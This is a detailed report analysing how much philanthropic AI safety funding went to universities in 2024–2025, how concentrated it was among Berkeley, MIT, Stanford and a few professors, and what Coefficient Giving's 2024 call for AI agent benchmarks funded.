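The 2026 round could be much larger. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million for a focused project, or $1 million to $5 million or more for a large collaboration, according to *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (Griffin, 2026). Two grants of $5 million would equal the whole first round. Oregon State University's notice to its own researchers, *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, gives the deadline as 17 May 2026. The programme page does not feature any projects from this call, so none can be counted yet.

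Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 fellowship programme also gives more money to academics than the first safety round did. Schmidt Sciences announced up to $12 million for 25 scholars in 2024, and Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025) reports more than $18 million for 28 academics the following year. Some of them work on safety. Philip Torr, one of the Oxford fellows, lists it among his interests, along with AI for science. This count excludes the fellowships because the programme's purpose is to help AI benefit humanity in general.

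The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems and the people who use them can cooperate, is far smaller. In July 2025 it listed five recent grants, worth roughly $570,000 at about 9.6 Swedish kronor to the dollar and $1.35 to the pound. About three quarters of the money went to three universities: $213,707 to Harvard, $150,974 to New York University and 639,830 kronor, or about $67,000, to Uppsala. That share could change a good deal, because the foundation had made four other grants in 2025 that it had not yet published.

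The hardware round is the only part of the Future of Life Institute's 2024 giving with a clear breakdown by recipient, and it accounts for $1 million of the $5 million in McAleese's estimate. The institute also funds fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who normally work at universities, so a good part of the other $4 million may count under the middle definition. There is no list of amounts for the year, so universities could have received anywhere from about $1 million to the full $5 million.

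### The AI Safety Fund and other mixed money

The AI Safety Fund pools money from companies and philanthropists. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) reported more than $5 million for 11 grantees. Four of them (36%) are universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Toronto. The announcement doesn't give individual amounts, but if all 11 grants were equal, the four universities would have received about $1.8 million in total.

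According to the Frontier Model Forum, the fund gets money from four companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic donors (Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation). There seems to be no published split between the two groups, so it is hard to tell how much of the money is philanthropic.

A count of philanthropy should exclude company money, even when it comes through a fund that philanthropists also support. In principle, the philanthropists' share should count. If they provided half of the money, for example, $0.9 million of the $1.8 million would be philanthropic. But Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn may include their contributions in their own totals, so some money could be counted twice. Since the philanthropists' share is unknown, it is better to report the AI Safety Fund separately and leave it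 out of the field-wide estimate.

The same problem arises with The Alignment Project, the British fund already excluded because a government body runs it. The UK AI Security Institute reports 60 grants in the first round and £27 million in total support. The backers include Schmidt Sciences, governments and companies. Schmidt Sciences' contribution could be counted under the middle definition, as a pass-through grant, if its size and the amount that reached universities were known.

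This kind of funding may become more common. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a joint call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. If the partners announce only a combined total, part of Schmidt Sciences' giving to academics will be harder to trace.

### Funders without a usable list

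Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the OpenAI Foundation are among the largest donors for 2025 and 2026, but there appear to be no public lists that show how much they give to universities. The only grant that can be counted is the OpenAI Foundation's $950,000 to Berkeley in 2024, and it is a borderline case. It came from a nonprofit, but it was for superalignment, and this report excludes the superalignment grant programme that OpenAI ran as a company.

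Longview is the most important omission for 2024. The $60 million reported for 2025 was more than twice the 2024 figure, which suggests that it directed roughly $30 million or less in 2024. Some of that may have gone to universities, and some may already be included in other donors' totals.

### A field-wide estimate for 2024

The low estimate includes only grants known to have gone directly to universities. The high estimate uses the middle definition and assumes universities got as much as they plausibly could have where the data are poor. Two grants need to be added to the last section's figures for Coefficient Giving: $0.9 million to the University of Texas at Austin, which is missing from the unofficial copy of its list, and $2 million to Mila. Open Philanthropy describes the Mila grant as two years of support for AI safety research, and Longterm Wiki dates it to May 2024.

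The low figure for Coefficient Giving is therefore $20.9 million, the sum of $20 million and $0.9 million. The high figure is $35.4 million, which also includes FAR.AI's $12 million for regranting, the $2 million for Mila and $0.5 million for Cambridge in America. The total of $92 million is the $86 million in the unofficial copy plus the missing Texas grant and the $5.1 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

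| 2024 | All AI safety grants | Universities, low | Universities, high | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $92.0 million | $20.9 million | $35.4 million | Good, without small grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | $13.2 million (AI only) | $1.5 million | $2.0 million | Good |
| Initiative Committee | $16.6 million | $0.4 million | $4.4 million | Good |
| Hardware round, all donors | $4.1 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | Good |
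| Future of Life Institute, other grants | $4.0 million | $0 | $4.0 million | Poor |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.0 million | $0 | $1.4 million | Poor |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | Partial |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1.0 million | $0 | $1.0 million | One grant |
| Manifund and others | $2.5 million | $0 | $0 | Poor |
| Total | $137.8 million | $24.2 million | $49.6 million | |

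The Cooperative AI Foundation's row includes only the two grants that began in 2024, both to universities. Universities may also have received money from Manifund and the other small donors, but even if they received all $2.5 million, the high share would rise by less than two percentage points.

Dividing the university money by the total gives:

- low: $24.2 million ÷ $137.8 million = 18%;
- high: $49.6 million ÷ $137.8 million = 36%.

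These shares are based on Coefficient Giving's grant list. Replacing the $92 million with Coefficient Giving's own figure of $168 million raises the total to $213.8 million and lowers the shares to 11% and 23%, assuming none of the additional $76 million went to universities. The widest defensible range is therefore 11% to 36%.

A narrower range of 18% to 27% is more useful for most purposes. The 27% is the high estimate without FAR.AI's $12 million, most of which had not reached anyone by the end of 2024. It is still generous, because it counts all of the Future of Life Institute's other grants as going to universities.

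The low estimate of 18% is below Coefficient Giving's 23% for the year because the other funders give a smaller share to universities. Together they gave about $3.3 million of their $45.8 million, or 7%, directly to universities. Coefficient Giving provided 86% of the identified university money but two thirds of all the grant money in the table. Mistakes in counting the smaller funders therefore affect the field-wide share much less than mistakes about Coefficient Giving. For instance, removing the Fairness Track grants lowers it from 18% to 17%.

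Adding Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 fellowships would change the share more. If all $12 million counted as university money for AI safety, the low estimate would rise from 18% to 24%. Adding $30 million for Longview to the total, and nothing to the university money, would lower the estimate from 18% to 14%.

The same calculation for 2025 gives a university share of 5% to 23%, a range too wide to be of much use. The low end assumes universities received the $27.7 million identified from Coefficient Giving, about $1.5 million from Schmidt Sciences and a few hundred thousand dollars from the others, out of the highest available total of $554 million. The high end assumes they received 22% of Coefficient Giving's $351 million, all $10 million from Schmidt Sciences and the $1.4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, out of the stricter total of $391 million.

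A complete copy of Coefficient Giving's 2025 list would remove most of this uncertainty. Coefficient Giving's missing grants account for about $49.5 million of the uncertainty in the university total, compared with $8.5 million for Schmidt Sciences and about $1.2 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

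## How concentrated the university money is

Berkeley, Stanford, MIT, New York University (NYU), Oxford and Cambridge received about $72 million of the $102 million in AI safety funding that went directly to universities from 2016 to mid-2025, or 71%, according to Coefficient Giving's list. On this list, the six did get most of the academic money, as is commonly claimed, but it was split unevenly among them. Berkeley and MIT alone got just over half of the $102 million, while NYU and Cambridge together got less than 3%.

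The sums in this section are calculated from the same unofficial copy of the grant list, with its $190,000 cut-off, read up to early October 2026, except where a funder's page gives the amount. Unless stated otherwise, they use the narrow definition and leave out CSET.

### The six-university share and the Herfindahl index

The six-university share is a fraction:

six-university share = (grants to Berkeley + Stanford + MIT + NYU + Oxford + Cambridge) ÷ all university grants

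The six universities' combined share, 71%, is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the money was divided among them. It would be the same if each had received about 12% of the money or if Berkeley had received the whole 71%.

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market, picks up that difference. It takes each recipient's share of the money, squares it, and adds up the squares:

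H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first university's share of all university grants, s₂ the second's, and so on for all n universities. Squaring the shares gives large recipients much more weight than small ones. If one university got everything, H would be 1. If ten universities got equal amounts, H would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

| University | Grants | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
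| Berkeley | $30.0 million | 29.4% | 0.087 |
| MIT | $21.8 million | 21.4% | 0.046 |
| Stanford | $9.0 million | 8.8% | 0.008 |
| Oxford | $8.7 million | 8.5% | 0.007 |
| NYU | $2.1 million | 2.1% | 0.000 |
| Cambridge | $0.8 million | 0.8% | 0.000 |
| The six together | $72.4 million | 71% | 0.148 |
| All other universities | $29.6 million | 29% | About 0.01 |
| Total | $102 million | 100% | About 0.16 |

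The 0.01 for the other universities assumes that at least ten of them shared the money fairly evenly. The exact split hardly affects the index, because the squares of small shares are tiny. The index would also be about 0.16 if six or seven universities had divided all the money equally. Berkeley and MIT account for more than four fifths of the index. Excluding those two, the other four have 41% of the remaining money.

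The funder's pages support most of these totals. Open Philanthropy lists five AI grants to MIT, worth $21,769,360. It also lists four to the University of Oxford, worth $6,739,621, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute received another $1,995,425 under the AI heading. The funders' pages show twelve Berkeley grants above the cut-off, which total $28.9 million, so $30 million is plausible.

Cambridge's $0.8 million consists of two pass-through grants to Cambridge in America. One is the data science benchmark grant, and the other, according to Open Philanthropy, is $250,000 over four years for David Krueger's machine learning research. Cambridge therefore has no known direct grants under the narrow definition. Without the two pass-through grants, the six-university share is 71%.

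The case for including NYU among the six is also weak. Its total is a single grant of $2,077,350, which Open Philanthropy made through an open call, for a benchmark (a standard test) of how well AI agents carry out cyber operations. The same call funded a similar benchmark at the University of Maryland for $1,721,079. On the unofficial copy, Mila, Hebrew University and Maryland each received more than NYU. Mila's grants count in this ranking only where the funder paid a university. The two Maryland grants on the funders' pages total $1.94 million, slightly less than NYU's, so Maryland and NYU are best treated as level. Even so, the grant list gives no reason to name NYU and Cambridge ahead of these three.

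### How CSET changes the ranking

Adding the $101.9 million for CSET makes Georgetown the largest recipient, with half of the new total of about $204 million. The original six receive the same amount as before, but their share drops to between 35% and 36%.

The Herfindahl index, by contrast, nearly doubles, from 0.16 to 0.29. Georgetown's half contributes 0.5² = 0.25. The other universities' shares are halved, so their squares fall to a quarter of their previous size, and their contribution drops from 0.16 to 0.04.

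Including CSET makes the money more concentrated, but it lowers the six-university share because CSET's university is not on the usual list of six. The index is the better measure of concentration, since the six-university share only tests a claim about those six universities.

### Whether Oxford, Cambridge and NYU rise

Of the three, only Oxford's total could rise much if grants under other headings were included. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, totalling $20.4 million. Only the $1,995,425 mentioned above is under the AI heading. Another $115,652 is for biosecurity, and the rest is under "Global Catastrophic Risks" or its capacity building programme, including $4.7 million for two rounds of a programme for research scholars and $939,263 for doctoral positions.

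The largest of these, $12,250,810 in July 2018, was for several subjects at once. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes a series of awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years, part of it conditional on successful hiring. The money was for work on the risks of advanced AI, on biosecurity, and on "macrostrategy", the study of how present decisions affect humanity's long-term future. How much of it went to AI is unclear, so Oxford's total depends on an assumption:

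- If none of the institute's money under other headings was for AI safety, Oxford has $8.7 million and ranks just behind Stanford.
- If a third of the 2018 award was, Oxford has $12.8 million and ranks third.
- If everything except the biosecurity grant was, Oxford has $27.1 million, ahead of MIT and close to Berkeley.

The 2018 award explicitly covered both biosecurity and AI, so the last assumption is too generous and the first is too strict. Third place is the most likely result. Even the most generous assumption raises the six universities' share only from 71% to 75%, because it adds the extra $18.3 million to both their funding and the total.

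The other headings add nothing to NYU's total. Apart from the cyber benchmark, the NYU grants on Open Philanthropy's list are for work such as fish welfare, wild animal welfare, genetics and urban expansion in Ethiopia. The pooled grant of April 2022 does add to the total. The earlier version of Open Philanthropy's page names 19 academics at 17 institutions, including Samuel Bowman and He He at NYU. If every recipient got an equal share of the $14,459,002, NYU researchers received $1.2 million. Adding that, $150,974 from the Cooperative AI Foundation and $40,000 through BERI brings NYU's total to about $3.5 million. This is more than 1.5 times its total on the list, but still far below Stanford's.

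The Long-Term Future Fund and BERI add only about $240,000 for Cambridge, all for work with Krueger. This brings the university's total to about $1 million.

Some of the other funders support a different set of universities. The four universities in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 hardware round were all outside the six, as were the four that received grants from the AI Safety Fund and those behind the five identified projects in the first Schmidt Sciences safety round. Berkeley or Stanford may well be behind some of the unidentified Schmidt projects. These grants are small next to Coefficient Giving's, so they could not lower the field's six-university share by much.

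### Year by year

The yearly shares vary even more than the universities' share of all grants, again because one award can make up most of a year's total. For some early years the figure is only a minimum, based on grants with a known recipient.

| Award year | University grants | Six-university share | Recipient universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5.8 million | At least 96% | 1 or 2 |
| 2017 | $9.0 million | At least 53% | At least 4 |
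| 2018 | $1.5 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2019 | $1.3 million | At least 85% | 1 or 2 |
| 2020 | $1.1 million | At least 50% | At most 4 |
| 2021 | $20 million | At least 78% | At least 4 |
| 2022 | $14 million | About 94% | At least 3 |
| 2023 | $5 million | At least 58% | 6 |
| 2024 | $20 million | About 41% | 16 |
| 2025 (partial) | $24 million | About 73% | About 9 |

The minimums are probably close to the actual totals, because only about $3 million of the six universities' $72 million can't be assigned to a particular year. The other $69 million is already counted in the minimums or in the figures for 2022, 2024 and 2025.

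Coefficient Giving made seven grants to six universities in 2023. In 2024 it made 21 grants to 16 universities, mainly because of open calls for proposals. The largest known award in 2024, $2,937,000 to Stanford, was about 15% of that year's university money, while MIT's grant in 2022 was 94% of the university money that year. The Herfindahl index was about 0.89 in 2022 and probably below 0.1 in 2024.

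The share rose again in 2025 because of a few awards to familiar recipients. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative got $5.4 million, MIT got $3.6 million, and Berkeley got about $7.3 million in four grants. Together these make up more than two thirds of the university money in the partial data. Four university grants are known to be missing from the copy of the 2025 data, and adding them lowers the share only from 73% to 70%.

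Averages over several years are steadier. The six universities received about 83% of the university money from 2016 to 2022 and about 58% from 2023 to 2025. Part of that fall comes from the missing pooled grant. Six of the grant's 19 named academics worked at one of these universities: two at Stanford, two at NYU, one at MIT and one at Berkeley. If the academics' money is split equally among them, including it lowers the six universities' share from 83% to 74% for the earlier period and from 71% to 67% for the whole decade. It also raises the number of recipient institutions in 2022 from three to 18.

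Payments are likely to be more concentrated than awards in a year with few new awards, such as 2023. Granted AI, a company that sells grant-search tools and summarises foundations' tax records, lists 2023 payments from Good Ventures of $6 million to MIT's research on AI trends and $2.1 million to CHAI. If those figures are right, two groups were paid $8.1 million in a year when all universities got $5 million in new awards. Universities were still receiving payments from older multi-year grants, most of which were at Berkeley and MIT.

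### One centre and four professors

The money is even more concentrated by research group than by university. CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, received three grants worth $17.7 million, or 59% of Berkeley's total. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, received four grants worth $20.3 million, or 93% of MIT's total. Together, these two groups received 37% of the money Coefficient Giving gave directly to universities.

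Three more professors bring the figure to half:

| Research leader | University | Identified grants above the cut-off | Part of all university money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Thompson | MIT | $20.3 million | 20% |
| Stuart Russell (CHAI) | Berkeley | $17.7 million | 17% |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | $6.0 million | 6% |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley | $3.7 million | 4% |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley | $3.7 million | 4% |
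| Total | | $51.5 million | 50% |

CHAI is a centre with several senior researchers, some of them at other universities, so its row overstates what one person controls. The amount in Steinhardt's row is probably too low, because it leaves out a March 2022 grant whose size is not given on the page that mentions it.

Thompson's grants show how far one line of research can determine a university's rank. The first, in November 2020, was for $550,688. According to Open Philanthropy, it was to study how better algorithms affect economic growth, gather data on the performance of machine learning methods and the computing power they use, and estimate what deep learning projects cost. In March 2022 the funder awarded $13,277,348 over four years so that Thompson could hire staff and expand his lab. It added $2,911,324 over four years in July 2023, when the previous grant still had more than two years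 to run, and $3,600,000 in 2025. (The four-year term of the 2022 award also settles a point left open earlier. With the three largest university grants spread over their terms, universities' share of all grants in 2022 was about 13%, slightly below the 15% that a three-year guess gave.)

Coefficient Giving classifies this as work on the risks of advanced AI, and forecasts of AI progress help in judging how urgent those risks are. But a reader who takes "AI safety research" to mean making AI systems reliable would probably not include a cost model for deep learning. Without Thompson's grants, MIT's total would be $1.43 million, all from one grant on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand inputs meant to fool them). MIT would then rank below NYU, and the six-university share would fall from 71% to 64%. Removing CHAI as well would lower it to 54%.

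The work at Stanford is closer to the usual idea of safety research, and most of it also depends on one person. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* records $1,337,600 over four years from July 2017 for Liang and three graduate students. He received a second grant in 2021, of $1.5 million over three years, and another $250,000 paid for an additional engineer on his project for testing language models. The $2,937,000 in 2024 was for a benchmark of how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks. Liang therefore led about two thirds of the Stanford work on the list by value. The missing 2025 grant would make Stanford a little less dependent on him, because Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* names a colleague, Tatsunori Hashimoto, as the project's leader.

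Berkeley is the only one of the six with several large, independent groups. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1,111,000 for Steinhardt to pay students, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* records the $2,587,634 in 2025 for his lab's computing. Song received $330,000 for work on adversarial robustness and later, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*, $3,390,000 over three years to measure how well AI systems can carry out every stage of a cyberattack. The $1,450,016 in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* and the grant to the InterACT Lab are separate from Steinhardt's and Song's funding. Excluding CHAI, Berkeley received $12.3 million, more than Stanford's total on the list.

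### Talent, repeat grants and nearness

The concentration has three plausible explanations: the researchers are at these universities, the funder keeps supporting people it already knows, or it favours nearby universities. These are hard to separate because Berkeley and Stanford fit all three.

#### Where the researchers are

The natural baseline would be each university's share of AI safety papers. If the six produced 70% of the papers, their 71% share of the money would need no further explanation. There appears to be no published count, and it would be hard to make one because people could disagree about whether, for example, a paper on adversarial robustness is about safety. Papers are also partly a result of earlier grants, so a university that got $30 million should have published more than one that got nothing.

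The pooled grant of 2022 is a rough substitute because the funder chose the recipients from people who answered an open call. The six universities had 32% of the 19 named academics, compared with 71% of the listed money. Oxford and Cambridge had none, and 13 of the 17 institutions were outside the six. The 41% share in 2024, which also had open calls, is much closer to 32% than to 71%.

This comparison rests on a small sample of nineteen people, and four more professors joined the list later. Researchers who already had large grants had less reason to apply, and Steinhardt received separate support a month earlier, so the call probably understates how many of the field's established researchers worked at the six. It also counts people rather than money, and a good researcher with a large lab can use more money than an equally good one with a small lab. Even so, the gap is large and suggests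 that good researchers were more widely spread than the money.

#### Repeat grants

Follow-up grants account for a good part of the gap. After their first awards, CHAI, Thompson, Liang and Steinhardt received at least $36 million in renewals, supplements or grants that the funder's pages describe as following earlier support, more than a third of all direct university money. This total excludes Liang's and Song's benchmark grants because they came through open calls.

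Funders of science in general also tend to support the same institutions year after year. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) used the tax forms of 685,397 American nonprofits to trace nearly a million grants to research and higher education institutions between 2010 and 2019. It found that 69% of funding relationships continued the next year, compared with 8% in a randomised version of the same network. Relationships were more likely to continue the longer they had lasted, with the chance of another year rising from over 80% after two consecutive years to nearly 90% after seven. Among grants specifically for research, 64% were repeated the next year.

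These percentages can't be compared directly with Coefficient Giving's record, because a foundation that pays a university every year shows up in tax data as a repeat donor, while a five-year grant to CHAI appears once on an award list. In the study, the median donor gave about the same in later years as at the start, but CHAI's support rose from an average of $1.1 million a year to $2.4 million when Coefficient Giving renewed it, and Thompson's second grant was 24 times his first. Habit alone doesn't explain these increases. Coefficient Giving seems to have used small or early grants to learn about researchers and then committed much more to the ones it liked.

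Liang's first grant shows how much contact this could involve. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant* records $25,000 in March 2017 so that he could spend significant time on the funder's investigation of whether to give his group a much larger grant. He received the $1.3 million two months later. Paying him was fair, since the investigation took time from his research and might have ended in a refusal. But a professor the funder had never heard of could not reach that stage, however good their work was.

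However, Liang, Song and Hashimoto later won grants through open calls. Together with funding for NYU's cyber benchmark, those grants total $10.3 million. A funder's staff may still favour applicants they know, but these researchers at least had to compete with others working on the same subject. Repeat support and talent can therefore both help explain Stanford's and Berkeley's share of the money. Early grants probably went to strong researchers, and the money then helped them become stronger applicants.

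#### Nearness to the funder

Coefficient Giving's offices are in San Francisco, and Good Ventures is based in Palo Alto, next to Stanford. Berkeley and Stanford received $39 million, or 38% of the direct university money. The American study compares states, so for comparison with it we can leave out Oxford and Cambridge, which raises the share to 42%. Any grants to other Californian universities would raise it further.

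Shekhtman and colleagues found that 49% of American philanthropic money for science stays in the donor's state, compared with 4.5% if funders chose recipients nationwide at random. The figure is 35% for research grants, and it averages 30% among 27 large foundations with an explicit research mission, which often use formal calls open to applicants from anywhere. Coefficient Giving's preference for California, at around 40%, is therefore a little stronger than normal for a large science funder. Including CSET in Washington would lower it to about 20%, well below normal.

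Granted AI reports that 476 of the 887 Good Ventures grants in its tax data, or 54%, went to organisations in California. The count covers every cause, from malaria to housing, and includes many small grants, so it provides little evidence about university funding. It does suggest that the foundation's networks are strongest in California, where it is based.

The study's random baseline is easy to exceed, though, and exceeding it doesn't show that donors overlook merit. It treats every recipient as equally likely to get a grant, so any donor who lives near excellent universities will look biased. A donor in San Francisco who judged AI research purely on quality would still send a lot of money to Berkeley and Stanford. California also has more universities than most states, so its own random baseline would be higher than the national average. Shekhtman and colleagues suggest that many foundations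 may simply have limited contact with researchers elsewhere.

Nearness to the funder can't explain the grants to MIT, Oxford or Georgetown, which together received far more than Berkeley and Stanford if CSET is counted. It may have made the difference for some smaller grants, such as the $26,000 that Open Philanthropy lists for a workshop on AI alignment at Berkeley. Repeat support explains the large grants better. It directly fits more than a third of the money, with grants on both coasts, while nearness fits only the Californian grants.

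### Is the concentration a weakness?

The first argument against concentration is that it makes the funding depend on a few people. Professors retire, change subject or take jobs at AI companies, and a large grant cannot easily move to someone else. Oxford, for example, has lost both the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed, and GovAI, which left the university. The institute's $20.4 million was hardly wasted, because the research and the people remain, but Oxford no longer has the institute that the money helped build. Half of the direct university money is tied to one centre and four professors, so a few similar losses would leave universities with considerably less of what that money funded.

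Concentrating the money also narrows the range of ideas that get tried. Nobody knows yet which approach to AI safety will work, if any, and students tend to learn the approach of the lab where they train. The $38 million that the two largest groups have received would have paid for about 40 projects at the 2024 average of about $950,000 per university grant. Even if most had been worse than the average CHAI project, a few might have started a line of research that nobody at Berkeley or MIT was working on.

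Past relationships can also keep new universities out without anyone intending it. Shekhtman and colleagues predicted which foundations would fund which institutions in 2019 using only who had funded whom in 2018. Their method scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. They present it partly as a way for funders to diversify by finding institutions that fit their interests but that they have not yet supported. For a funder with only a few dozen university recipients, an open call is probably a better way to find them, and the jump from six recipient universities to 16 in a single year shows that it can work quickly.

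One defence of concentration is that the field was small. When Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) launched CHAI in 2016, few professors worked on AI safety, and spreading $5.6 million over twenty departments might have paid for twenty side projects. The funder said at the time that an academic centre could help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject. It later hoped that Liang's second grant would build a pipeline of younger researchers. On this view, funding a few early centres would produce the people a wider programme would need. The number of recipient universities had grown by 2024, as one would expect if this approach worked, although the rapid progress of AI must also have drawn many academics to the subject.

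Some costs also make large groups more practical to fund. Thompson needed full-time staff. Steinhardt's $2.6 million of computing is also for his students and other Berkeley affiliates, and ten labs with a tenth of that each could not run the same experiments. Managing one large grant takes less staff time than managing ten small ones, which mattered to a funder that had trouble hiring senior people.

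The concentration is also less unusual than the 71% figure suggests. A programme with a few dozen recipients will always look more concentrated than science as a whole, where the same study counted about 13,000 organisations with philanthropic support. Government money is more concentrated than philanthropy across science. The top 200 recipients of philanthropy get about a third of it, while 200 organisations receive 80% of the research grants from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation.

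The defence is strongest for Berkeley, where several groups in different areas of safety research have each received money, some of it through open calls. It is weaker for MIT, where 93% of the money went to a single programme on trends. If funders had been backing MIT's general strength in computer science, more than one or two of its many AI researchers should have received money. The programme may well be worth $20 million because Thompson's research is valuable to a funder that wants to forecast AI progress, but that is very little evidence of where the best safety researchers are.

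## Grants to academics after 2023

Universities received about four times as much grant money in 2024 as in 2023, although 2023 was an unusually low year. Most of the increase came from one open call for benchmarks that measure what AI agents can do, which Coefficient Giving ran with a very small staff. In 2025 Coefficient Giving had more grantmakers and opened a broader call for technical safety research, but the largest share of traceable university funding that year went to AI governance and the study of AI trends.

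As before, the sums are calculated from the unofficial grant list and the funders' own pages, last read in early October 2026. They use the narrow definition and exclude CSET.

### The call for benchmarks of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions it chooses, for example in a web browser. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was inviting proposals for benchmarks of such agents by November 2023, when it held a webinar for applicants. Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at nearly all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks could not settle this disagreement because most consisted of self-contained questions. The funder said a good benchmark would make sceptics more worried if agents did well on it and reassure worried experts if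 agents did badly.

Coefficient Giving wanted benchmark tasks drawn from real jobs, because it is unclear what a high score in a video game implies for the economy. The hardest tasks were to take a human expert at least a few hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, for instance through partial credit, because performance on several earlier benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50% in a short time. In return, it would accept benchmarks that needed human graders, had only ten or twenty tasks, or cost thousands of dollars to run.

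Academics applied with an expression of interest, on the same terms as nonprofits and independent researchers. Companies could apply too, for restricted grants. The funder expected to give each project $300,000 to $3 million, including computing costs, over six months to two years.

The rules excluded much of what academic safety researchers do. Coefficient Giving wanted to know how well agents perform when they don't refuse, so it did not accept proposals to test a model's values, its fairness, or whether it refuses harmful requests under attack. This ruled out work on adversarial robustness, which some of the funder's earlier university grants had supported.

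The call closed in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. A companion call for other research on the real-world effects of language models was open to the same kinds of applicants, but Coefficient Giving closed it in May 2024 after funding only $2 million.

### Who received the benchmark money

About three quarters of the university money on the 2024 list, or roughly $15 million of $20 million, paid for benchmarks and other evaluations. These are the largest grants that can be identified:

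| University | What the benchmark measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Cyberattacks | $2,937,000 |
| New York University | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 |
| Maryland | Cybersecurity | $1,721,079 |
| Princeton | Software engineering | $1,045,620 |
| Princeton | AI research and development | $863,143 |
| Berkeley | Software engineering | $739,866 |
| Carnegie Mellon | Web-based office work | $547,452 |
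| Total | | $9,931,510 |

The three cybersecurity grants total $6.7 million, a third of what universities received directly that year. Good Ventures dates the Maryland grant to October 2024, three months after the call closed, so some of the $25 million evidently appeared on the grant list late.

If all $15 million came through the call, universities received about 60% of its budget. The seven grants in the table alone make up 40%. Both shares are far above the 23% of the funder's total AI safety money that went to universities that year. Benchmarks may suit university laboratories better than most of what the funder supports, because a benchmark takes a year or two and has a clear end product, and doctoral students can do much of the work.

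*Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* (2024), a forum post, criticized two of these grants on the grounds that money meant for measuring a risk could help to create it, because the professors in charge were themselves developing agents. Karthik Narasimhan, who leads the larger project, at Princeton, describes building intelligent agents as his goal. Graham Neubig, who leads the one at Carnegie Mellon, co-founded All Hands AI, a company that makes an open-source agent for writing software.

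One commenter on the post accepted that a grant might subsidise harmful work, but argued that it is unusually easy to check whether someone has delivered a good benchmark. The commenter was more worried that developers would use the benchmarks as targets. The size of the grants was also disputed. Epoch AI was offering about $100,000 for a six-month contract to lead a mathematics benchmark, a tenth of the Princeton grant. The amounts were fairly normal for academic grants, though.

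Coefficient Giving had acknowledged on the page for the call that benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were greater. Max Nadeau, one of its grantmakers, said in the webinar that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement, although grantees would have to build capable agents to test.

There is some evidence that the benchmarks were useful. In Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, Berger reports that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them to check whether AI could help with cyberattacks or creating pandemics. This is the funder's assessment of its own grants, but the users Berger names are outside the field's charities. Berger also says that new benchmarks regularly became obsolete soon after release, so many of these may have been useful only briefly.

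Some applicants also knew what the funder wanted before others did. In the open call, Coefficient Giving thanks Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, both at Stanford, for comments on an earlier draft. Liang's project then received the largest grant in the table, and Hashimoto's won a benchmark grant in 2025. Asking leading researchers for advice is normal, and nothing suggests that the funder treated their applications differently.

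### How much went to evaluations

In October 2024 an analyst classified the technical safety grants in the funder's public database by subject, mostly from their titles. By this count, grants so far that year totaled $28 million, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Technical funding for everything else appeared to have fallen by more than 80%, from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The analyst worried that the grants would lead to an excellent understanding of when dangerous systems arrive, without preventing anyone from building them.

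Figures published later make the drop look much smaller. Coefficient Giving says the funder's technical safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024, and Berger puts all technical research projects that year at roughly $50 million. Berger attributes the $25 million for benchmarks to the same team, so it must be part of the $40 million, a question an earlier section left open. Benchmarks were therefore between half and five eighths of technical spending, and everything else came to between $15 million and $25 million.

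The starting point of $62.1 million is also doubtful, because the analyst counted every grant that did not look like policy work as technical. Ajeya Cotra's *New roles on my team* (2023) gives about $25 million for technical safety in 2022. Cotra ran the technical programme at the time, so her estimate is better evidence of what the funder regarded as technical. Compared with her estimate, spending on subjects other than benchmarks fell by at most 40% and may not have fallen at all.

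The analyst's point is well supported for universities, however. Excluding grants for benchmarks and evaluations, they received about $5 million in 2024, roughly what they had received for all subjects in 2023. Funding for university research on how models work inside, or how to train them to behave, appears to have grown little.

### The 2025 call for technical safety research

The next large call covered much of what the benchmark call had excluded. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. The main concern was misalignment, the possibility that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them. The call listed 21 research areas in five groups:

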